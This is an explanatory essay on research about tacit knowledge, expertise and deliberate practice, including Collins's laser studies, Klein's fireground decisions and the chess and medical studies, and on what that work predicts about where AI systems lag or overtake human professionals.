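# What research on expertise and tacit knowledge predicts about where AI lags human professionals

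## What is tacit knowledge, and how is expertise studied?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* (1967) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot say how they do it. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the slogan can be read in more than one way. Polanyi might have meant that nobody can put all of this knowledge into words at once, or that some of it can never be put into words. The difference matters a good deal for AI that trains mostly on text.

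Professionals with long experience have a lot of tacit knowledge. They can see which cue matters or sense that a result is wrong, often without being able to explain how. AI systems learn largely from what people have recorded, so many people expect them to be weakest where work depends on tacit knowledge. They may be right, but the expectation rests on claims about expertise that psychologists and sociologists have studied for decades, mostly without modern AI in mind.

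### The laser that would not work

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, came to the subject by studying how laboratories learned to build a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories he located in the summer of 1971 that had built the laser or were trying to. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build it from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, scientists told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had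 all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

The documents could lack very small details. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a builder working from a circuit diagram, who would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its high inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from firing. People who had been to a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode because they had seen it done there, and they did not need to know why. Thornton objects that if nobody knew the wire's length was important, it is odd to call this knowledge, since the short wire was just a by-product of copying. The objection has philosophical force, but it matters less for comparing performance, because one group could make the laser work and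 the other could not.

Secrecy also caused some of the failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Collins acknowledged that a laboratory might some day succeed using published sources, and he thought a new, experimental field was an unusually good place to find the effect.

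Collins later concluded that he had been treating different kinds of tacit knowledge as one, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separates three. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could say but have not said, either because they are keeping it secret or because they do not realize the learner needs to hear it. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living in a community, and it includes the rules of a language and the understanding that lets a cyclist get through traffic.

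The three kinds differ in how hard they are to write down. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins argued that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He meant that small steps from present understanding will not make collective knowledge explicit, and he declined to predict anything beyond that. He also stressed that a single skill usually mixes all three kinds. For example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how much variation between loaves is acceptable depends on what a community expects of its bread.

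### Who counts as an expert

Researchers must identify experts before they can compare them with novices or machines. Three research traditions do this differently, so a person sometimes counts as an expert in one tradition but not in another.

The expert-performance approach, which the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson did most to develop, judges expertise by results. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, follow Ericsson in defining expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The performance must be reproducible to rule out luck. Researchers measure it by giving everyone the same representative task, a method modeled on Adriaan de Groot's work on chess, in which players had to choose the best next move from a set position. *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research* explains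 that the position has to be fixed because the opening actions in a full game lead players into quite different problems, so their final scores are not comparable.

Researchers insist on results in reaction to the easier method of asking a profession who its best people are. *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* notes that people whose peers recognise them as experts sometimes do no better than novices, even on tasks central to their field. Larrick and Feiler give the example of astrologers, who can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without predicting anything.

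Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, relies on peers' judgments to identify experts. The field grew out of research in the 1980s by Gary Klein and colleagues on firefighting commanders. No two fires are alike and nobody ranks commanders by their results, so researchers look for a consensus among colleagues, together with some evidence that the consensus tracks real success. For example, if firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under a different captain, that captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, think this method is good enough to distinguish highly competent people from mediocre ones who have served just as long.

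Daniel Kahneman came from the third tradition, heuristics and biases, which studies the mental shortcuts people use and the errors that follow. Its researchers compare professionals' judgements with actual outcomes or with a formula's predictions. The tradition's view of experts began with Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which reviewed about 20 studies, most of them of clinical psychologists. In almost every case, simple statistical models forecast outcomes more accurately than the professionals, although the models used only part of the information the professionals had. Kahneman read the book while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate, and the feeling persisted even though reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

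Comparing experts with a statistical formula is a stricter test than relying on their colleagues' opinions of them. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still worse than a linear model, which is a weighted sum of a few variables. They nonetheless agree that intuition can be trusted where the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them. "As good as an expert" can therefore mean different things when applied to AI. A system could outperform the most respected people in a profession and still perform worse than a simple formula. It could also match them on a set task but lack the abilities their colleagues value them for.

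Naturalistic researchers also developed cognitive task analysis, the main method for getting at knowledge that experts do not volunteer. It uses semi-structured interviews about specific incidents rather than questions about an expert's general method, because people are poor at explaining their own decisions. Larrick and Feiler explain that steps a learner once took consciously become automatic with practice, and the expert loses sight of them. The best-known case concerns nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, including several that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. Some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study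 confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. Experts can therefore put some seemingly inexpressible knowledge into words when asked better questions, though these interviews yield inferences about how someone decided, not a recording of it.

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that convert text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of recorded text. The model predicts the next fragment, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that can be scored, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that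 must pass a set of checks. This training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

The newer method requires a record to predict or a score to improve, but it does not require anyone to state the rules of the skill. This is its main difference from the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s. Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that researchers built those systems by interviewing specialists and trying to write what they knew into code.

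Developers and outside researchers compare the finished systems using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred exam questions and their answer key. Benchmarks resemble Ericsson's approach in that everyone gets the same tasks and the results are counted. They also share its weakness, because the results are informative only if the tasks represent the work.

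### From expertise to a forecast

Together, these ideas form an argument that many people find persuasive. Some ability is central to expertise but missing from the data that AI systems learn from, or from the tests that developers use to judge them, so AI lags behind professionals in that ability, perhaps for good.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, offer a current example. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Although one of them called it professionally done, they all recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Their reasons included something about its style and the fact that they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn this kind of judgement mostly by talking within closed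 groups of specialists. Language models build on what scientists have written, so their grasp is insecure where knowledge is still forming. Collins and Thorne write in the abstract that the models "cannot or do not currently" have access to such talk, which leaves open the important question of whether this limit is permanent.

Each part of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, the claim that an ability is central can be wrong because experts' accounts of their own strategies are often incomplete and sometimes mistaken, so the ability they credit may not be what makes them good. The physicists' answers show how they sorted one paper, but not how often such sorting turns out to be right, which a researcher in Meehl's tradition would want to know first.

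An ability may be missing from the benchmarks or from the training data. If no benchmark covers it, a system may or may not have it. Absence from the training data is more serious, but what people leave unsaid may still be on record. Collins himself mentions neural networks that sort badly handwritten numerals into the correct ten classes without being given a rule for what makes a seven. Several of the physicists' clues, such as an unknown journal and authors who mainly cite one another, can be found in print by counting. People also eventually write down some of what they had left unsaid. By 1974 an unusually detailed article on the TEA laser had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

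Even if an ability is central to expertise and a machine lacks it, the machine may not lag, because it may get the same result in another way. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. The turn should therefore be tighter for a bigger wobble and wider at higher speed. No human can ride by working this out, but Collins observed that a robot with much faster reactions might. Thornton fairly complains that this describes the task of cycling and not what cyclists know, but the task is what matters for forecasting whether a machine will manage it.

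A *temporary gap* between AI and human professionals is one that more data, feedback, tools or scale of the present kind should close. A *durable gap*, which is what "perhaps for good" means here, is one that more training of the present kind would not close. A new method might still close it, just as Collins allows that someone may one day explain collective knowledge.

Collins's work on experimenters helps somewhat to tell the two apart. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. People may see what was left unsaid by watching each other work. Scientists may identify a factor that nobody had noticed. Someone may build the procedure into a device that needs no skill. Or the skill may spread from person to person without being put into words. Collins studied a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings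 when set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported remarkable values for some 20 years, and no Western laboratory could match them. A Glasgow team exchanged week-long visits with Moscow in 1998 and still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, during a second visit by a Moscow physicist, and one of its members later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

An AI system's disadvantage should be temporary where knowledge is eventually written down or built into a device, and is more likely to last where people can pass knowledge on only by working together. Collins's own candidate for a lasting gap is collective tacit knowledge, which he thinks a machine could acquire only through something like human socialisation.

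Some gaps are hard to classify as temporary or durable. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. About a year later, language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written in the meantime, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, which humans and models answered very differently, and they expect models to catch up by the same route. If they are right, each particular failure is temporary, but the tendency to fail on unfamiliar variants is durable. Researchers could test this by continuing to write unpublished puzzles and checking whether the models' first attempts improve.

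## What do ten years of practice give a professional?

The best-known evidence on how long practice changes the mind comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered better moves than weaker players did, though they did not consider more moves or look further ahead. Masters could also look at a position for about five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory, while players below master level did much worse.

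In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it on an empty one. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first try, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions. So the master's memory was better only for arrangements that occur in chess.

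Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory has room for only about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. To find these groups, Chase and Simon looked at the timing as players put down pieces. Players placed a few in quick succession and then paused, and a pause of two seconds or more seemed to mark the start of a new group. This work led to an estimate, which Kahneman and Klein repeat, that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. Nobody has counted the patterns, though a later computer simulation of chess recall also supported a figure of about 50,000.

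Three players make a very small sample, and later experiments taken together show that strong players do keep some advantage on random boards. Larrick and Feiler also point out that masters remember a board well because they understand how games unfold and can see what stage this one has reached, and that they do not win by memorising boards quickly.

Long practice also teaches people what to ignore. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, a list of its visible features, or the list followed by the photograph. Reading the list before seeing the photograph helped trainees but hindered family doctors and dermatologists, even though everything on the list was correct. The experienced doctors apparently had a way of looking that picked out the relevant features, and the list interfered with it. A complete written description can therefore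 be a poor substitute for what an expert sees, which is a bigger problem for a system that learns only from text than for one that also trains on the photographs.

### Practice is not the same as experience

People who have done a job for ten years can still get better at it. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, cite an old study of typesetters who had about ten years' experience. When their employer offered a bonus for better work, they improved by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks.

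Ericsson and colleagues thought work is a poor setting for learning because mistakes and missed deadlines are expensive, so people stick to methods they trust. People also rarely face the same difficulty twice in a row at work. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can work on that weakness several hundred times.

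Ericsson and colleagues called the second kind of activity deliberate practice. The learner must make an effort to improve at a task that suits what they already know, get immediate and informative feedback, and be able to repeat the task. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses the errors and decides when to move on to something harder. Ericsson and colleagues did not expect people to enjoy it much.

To test the idea, they recruited 30 student violinists at a music academy in West Berlin, in three groups of ten. Professors nominated the "best" group as possible international soloists and the "good" group from the same department. The third group was training to teach music. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By the age of 18 the best group had accumulated 7,410 hours on average, the good group 5,301 and the future teachers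 3,420. Middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras reported 7,336 hours by the same age, almost the same as the best students.

The students estimated these hours from memory. They also kept a diary for a week, which showed that they overestimated their current practice by about five hours. In the diaries, students in both the best and good groups practised alone for about 24 hours that week, compared with nine for the future teachers. The difference between the top two groups therefore depends on what they recalled about their childhoods.

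The study became famous through Malcolm Gladwell's "10,000-hour rule", which Ericsson rejected. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) calls the number arbitrary and estimates that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours of practice.

### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson's larger claim was that differences in practice mostly explain differences in how well people end up performing. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested this by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. It measured how much of the variance in performance practice explained, which is the square of the correlation between the two. This share can range from 0%, where knowing people's hours of practice would not help predict how they compare, to 100%, where it would be enough to predict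 this exactly.

Deliberate practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall, according to the corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). It explained 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sport, 5% in education and 1% in the professions.

The last figure is weak evidence against the idea that professionals owe their skill to practice. It comes from seven measurements covering 321 people, and hours of practice are hard to define for someone with a job. It also concerns differences between people, and everyone in a profession may improve enormously with training even if the hours do not predict who ends up best. Hambrick and colleagues, among Ericsson's main critics, agree that training can produce massive improvements. They cite a student who, after more than 200 hours of training, could remember 79 digits instead of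 seven.

People seem to need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club in which one player reached master level after 3,016 hours of practice and another needed 23,608.

Ericsson replied that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. He rejected 87 of them, often because nobody had recorded whether a teacher supervised the practice. Ericsson and Harwell later kept only the results that met their criteria and found that practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. They called ordinary professional work "naïve practice", meaning that people do the job as it comes.

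Ericsson had a point about what the studies counted, but he did not define deliberate practice consistently. Hambrick and colleagues show that he sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowed performers to design it themselves. He also rejected several of his own studies, which he had earlier cited as evidence for deliberate practice. His higher estimate rests on only 14 results, most of them from music, chess and other games, so it does not support the claim for professionals.

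Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised for 8,224 hours and the good ones for 9,844, which was not a statistically significant difference. The least accomplished group had practised for 4,558. Counting only teacher-designed practice did not explain performance any better. ScienceAlert's *Practising for 10,000 hours might not turn you into a star* reports that the original authors did not think this necessarily overturned their study, especially if the best and good groups are combined. Thousands of hours of practice separate serious violinists from less serious ones in both studies, but practice hours do not reliably separate the very good from the best.

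Macnamara et al. also sorted the activities by how predictable they were. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. This finding attracted less argument, but it may be the most useful one for forecasting AI.

### Do doctors get better with experience?

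Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 62 studies that related doctors' knowledge or quality of care to their years in practice. In 32 of them, doctors who had practised for longer provided lower-quality care. Choudhry told the Harvard Gazette (2005) that the results were "paradoxical" because most people assume that clinical experience improves care.

It is hard to know what causes the decline. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that a doctor's age, years since training and number of patients seen all rise together. Memory may get worse, or the standards may have changed since medical school. Some doctors also specialise and lose skills they no longer need.

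The review's results also depend on what its studies measured. In 15 of them, doctors with more years in practice were less likely to follow the standards for diagnostic and screening tests. Someone who learned an older standard would do badly on this measure without having become any worse at recognising a sick patient. The result still matters, because patients are better off when their doctors keep up. The review is good evidence that years of practice do not keep a professional's knowledge current, but much weaker evidence about the kind of judgement that neonatal nurses showed when they spotted infections early.

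In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts do familiar tasks quickly and accurately but struggle when the task changes. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can alter them or invent new ones. A cook who has made a sauce perfectly a thousand times may still be unable to make it when an ingredient is missing, unless she knows what the ingredient does and can find a replacement. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive more easily when conditions vary and they are free to experiment. Busy workplaces often discourage experiments, for the reasons that Ericsson and colleagues gave.

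Some professionals do develop this deeper understanding. Larrick and Feiler report that kidney specialists faced with a complex set of symptoms draw on basic science more than medical students do. But a professional who spends ten years on similar cases without learning how they turned out could easily become a routine expert whose routines are out of date.

### Practice and reinforcement learning

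Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts, is much like deliberate practice. Just as a violinist repeats a difficult passage with small changes, a language model makes many attempts at the same problem, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random.

The model usually gets poorer feedback than a musician. Violinists can hear where a note went wrong, and a good teacher can explain why. The model may get only a pass or fail for an attempt many pages long, with no indication of which step caused the failure. Developers can also score individual steps, but this takes more work, and someone has to decide what a good step looks like.

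The difficulty of practice problems matters for both people and AI models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program compares the score of each attempt with the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If the attempts all fail or all pass, there is no difference to learn from. When the chance of passing is *p*, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the model always fails or always passes and highest when it passes half the time. Developers therefore look for problems that the model can solve sometimes, much as a music teacher picks a piece that is slightly too hard for the student.

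The largest difference is in the number of attempts. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in training. The slowest master in Buenos Aires would have played only 23,608 games if all 23,608 hours had gone to one-hour games. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts with what it has learned from a great deal of text, but it still typically needs far more attempts than a person.

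This is a serious handicap when scores take a long time to arrive. Suppose that learning a skill takes *R* rounds, each building on the one before. If the attempts in a round take time *a* and their scores arrive after a delay *d*, training takes *R*(*a* + *d*). More computers allow more attempts in each round, but they cannot make the scores arrive sooner. Training for 1,000 rounds takes less than 17 hours if each round lasts one minute, but 5,000 years if each lasts five years.

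AI should therefore catch up with professionals first where attempts are easy to repeat and quickly scored, because needing many attempts hardly matters there. A learner that needs fewer attempts has an advantage when attempts are hard to repeat or results take years.

### The test in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test this prediction. A proof-checking language such as Lean lets a computer confirm that every step of a proof follows from the rules, so a model can try many proofs without waiting for a human referee.

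The results of late 2026 fit the prediction well. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026). The main result has a proof in Lean.

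AI has made similar progress on algorithms. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

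Both results go well beyond catching up with humans, since no one had solved either problem. They are also hard to describe as routine expertise, because the model had no working procedure to copy.

These results are less decisive about why AI succeeded in mathematics first. One explanation is that answers can be scored quickly, but mathematicians also write down an unusually large part of their reasoning, and AI companies have put a lot of effort into a subject where success is easy to demonstrate. A better test would compare tasks that are equally well documented but differ in how long the results take to arrive.

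The results also provide little evidence about slow decisions, such as a doctor choosing a treatment for a chronic disease or a head teacher changing how a school teaches reading. A proof is correct or incorrect on the day someone writes it, whereas a treatment may look successful for a year and fail after ten. Developers can train a model on a faster substitute, such as whether the doctor followed the guidelines, but this makes the model better at following guidelines, which may not be the same as keeping patients well. Larrick and Feiler also note that human expertise transfers very little from one field to another. If the same is true of AI, a model that gets better at proofs will not get much better at slow decisions as a result.

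Slow results are a problem for professionals too. If a doctor's decisions take five years to show results, a 40-year career has time for only about eight rounds of making a decision, seeing the result and adjusting. The doctor may also never hear what happened to many of the patients. A model can train on the records of thousands of patients at once, including patients other doctors treated decades ago. But those records cover only the treatments that doctors chose, so neither the doctor nor the model can look up how a patient would have done on a different one.

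## How do experts decide without comparing options?

A fire commander often learns within minutes whether a decision worked, while a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment did. This fast feedback gives commanders a good chance to learn from experience, and they have to use what they have learned very quickly. In 1985 the US Army hired a small Ohio company run by the psychologist Gary Klein to find out how they make these decisions.

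Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) found in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that fire commanders usually considered only one option. They had expected commanders to save time by comparing only two, and thought even this was a radical hypothesis. Commanders at a fire don't have time to follow the standard account of good decision-making, in which people list their options, score each one on everything that matters, and pick the highest total. With four options and five criteria, this takes 20 separate judgements.

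### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who each had at least 12 years of firefighting experience and averaged 23. The officers described 32 incidents, mostly fires, that had been difficult to command. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back through it to build a timeline, and asked what the officer had seen and known at each point and what else they could have done.

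This produced 156 decision points, or moments when the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of them (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what such situations usually call for, without considering alternatives. At 11, the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to invent a response. At the other 18, officers compared options, but only on one or two grounds, such as speed or safety. They made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute, and often did not feel that they were making decisions.

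The 81% figure depends on what counts as a decision. Officers could seldom name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested one themselves. It is not very surprising that an expert failed to consider a novice's mistake. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but comparisons were rare even though the researchers had asked for difficult incidents, where comparisons should have been most common.

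Officers compared options much more often at one fire that was unfamiliar to them. A tank ruptured and caught fire at an oil pumping station in the middle of winter, and the fire companies of six small towns, which had never seen anything like it, took a week to contain it. Their chiefs compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, while officers in all the other incidents combined did so at 10 of 134. One commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". The chiefs succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had experience of such fires and could immediately see what to do. Deciding as a group may explain some of the chiefs' deliberation, but their long experience of ordinary fires clearly did not give them a pattern to recognise here.

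### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. The expert begins by recognising a type of situation. In Klein's later versions, the expert knows from this which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action and does it if it seems to work. If they see a problem, they change the action. If they cannot fix the problem, they drop the action and consider the next most typical one.

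In one of the incidents, a commander answered a call about a fire in the basement of an apartment building. He suspected burning rubbish, and saw no smoke at the front. In the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute past the ceiling. This was a familiar type of fire, one with a vertical path through the building, and firefighters usually attack such fires from above. He thought he could still contain it, so he sent a hose to the second floor without considering evacuating the building.

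The fire did not behave as he expected. It had already passed the third floor, and when he inspected the building again he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He pictured the fire going up the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall. This was now a different type of situation, and his main goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered before, now had to stay clear. He immediately called for more crews to keep them clear and to search the fourth floor.

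This commander used his imagination mainly to work out what the fire had done. A rescue in the same study is a better example of testing an action. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a highway sign. The commander thought of the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and he realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then looked for a simple way to use the strap differently and found none. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder and can be fastened from behind. He considered these four ideas in less than a minute and never compared one with another.

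The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have used a rope. Klein and colleagues were studying how commanders decide, not how well they decide. As this rescue shows, someone who stops at the first idea that seems workable may miss a better one, and may also be wrong about whether it works.

The method is fast only if good ideas come early. Suppose each idea has an independent chance *p* of being workable, and the expert can tell whether it is. The expert will then consider 1/*p* ideas on average, which is 1.25 if *p* is 80% but 10 if *p* is 10%. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Klein and his colleagues thought Simon had not explained how people find such an option without working through many others. They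 proposed that experience makes a good option come to mind first.

### Is the first idea a good one?

Researchers can test this in chess, because grandmasters and computer programs can rate every move. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) asked players to think aloud about difficult positions and looked at the first move each player considered. These moves were much better than chance.

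This test is fairly easy to pass, since most legal moves in a chess position are poor. A harder test is whether a player's first idea beats the player's later ones. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which 34 players, including grandmasters, made a quick choice and then suggested other moves. They came up with about three moves on average, and the quality fell from the first to the second to the third. Most players chose better moves without time pressure, but the very best players did equally well either way.

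Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 generally weaker players. The first moves these players thought of were not clearly better than their later ones. This suggests that first ideas become especially reliable only at a high level of skill, which would make sense if they come from a large store of patterns. But the experiment used only four positions, one of which had six good alternatives, so it was hard for a first move to stand out. The players' considered choices were also no better than their quick ones, so distrusting their intuition would not have helped them much.

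Experts can still recognise the wrong thing. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe how this led the US Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress. Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Steve Wolf, who studied naval officers, proposed in 1996 that experts also criticise their own recognition. They first check whether they have time, whether a mistake would be serious and whether anything is unusual. If further thought seems worthwhile, they look for gaps in their explanation, evidence that conflicts with it, and assumptions that may be false. For example, an officer who thinks an approaching aircraft is attacking might ask why it is climbing. If there is no time, the officer acts on the first impression.

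### Can we trust what the commanders remembered?

The main objection to the fireground study is that it relies on what people remembered in interviews. Thirteen of the 32 incidents had happened more than a year before the interviews. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do not know what influenced their judgement and give a plausible reason instead. A commander might have forgotten the options he rejected, or compared them too quickly to notice.

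Klein and his colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, and never just asked why they acted. The interviewers also looked for deliberate comparisons first, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none. An officer who wanted to please them would therefore have described a comparison, but the officers insisted that they had not made one. The researchers still offered their results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

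I think this answers the worry that interviewers put ideas into the officers' heads well, but it cannot rule out comparisons the officers were unaware of. The chess experiments help a little because they record moves as players think of them, but they do not show how a player's brain came up with the first one. This matters to psychologists, but a forecast about AI depends more on whether a machine can do the same job.

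### Which of these steps can AI perform?

By 2024, AI could play chess extremely well using something like recognition. Conventional chess programs search through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network that did not look ahead during play. They took positions from 10 million games and used Stockfish, a conventional program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict these estimates from the position alone. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

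Unlike commanders, this network compared options. It scored every legal move and played the best one, although it did not search. It also learned from a program that does search, so much of the calculation had been done before the game started. Human masters spend years analysing positions too, so this training is not a reason to dismiss the result. But a chess program receives the whole position in a form it can use, whereas professionals often have to find out what is going on.

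Medicine is a better test of this. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. Microsoft announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and human physicians both had to question simulated patients and order tests before diagnosing them. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, explained this design in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

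*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a man had a fever and breathing failure. A second language model had the full case file and revealed a finding only if the doctor or AI system asked for it. If the file had no result for a test they ordered, this model made up one consistent with the rest of the case, because a missing result would have hinted that the test was unnecessary. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model graded the final diagnosis and counted it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true one.

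In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Generalist physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

MAI-DxO does well by constantly writing out the kind of comparison between options that fire commanders skip. In the 2025 version, one member of the simulated panel keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, much as Cohen and his colleagues thought experts criticise their own first impressions.

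The panel may not be the main reason for its accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on its own with a simple prompt, already far ahead of the physicians. With the panel, o3 scored 79.9% while spending less than a third as much on tests and visits, and it scored 85.5% with the most accurate version of the panel. Across models from various companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

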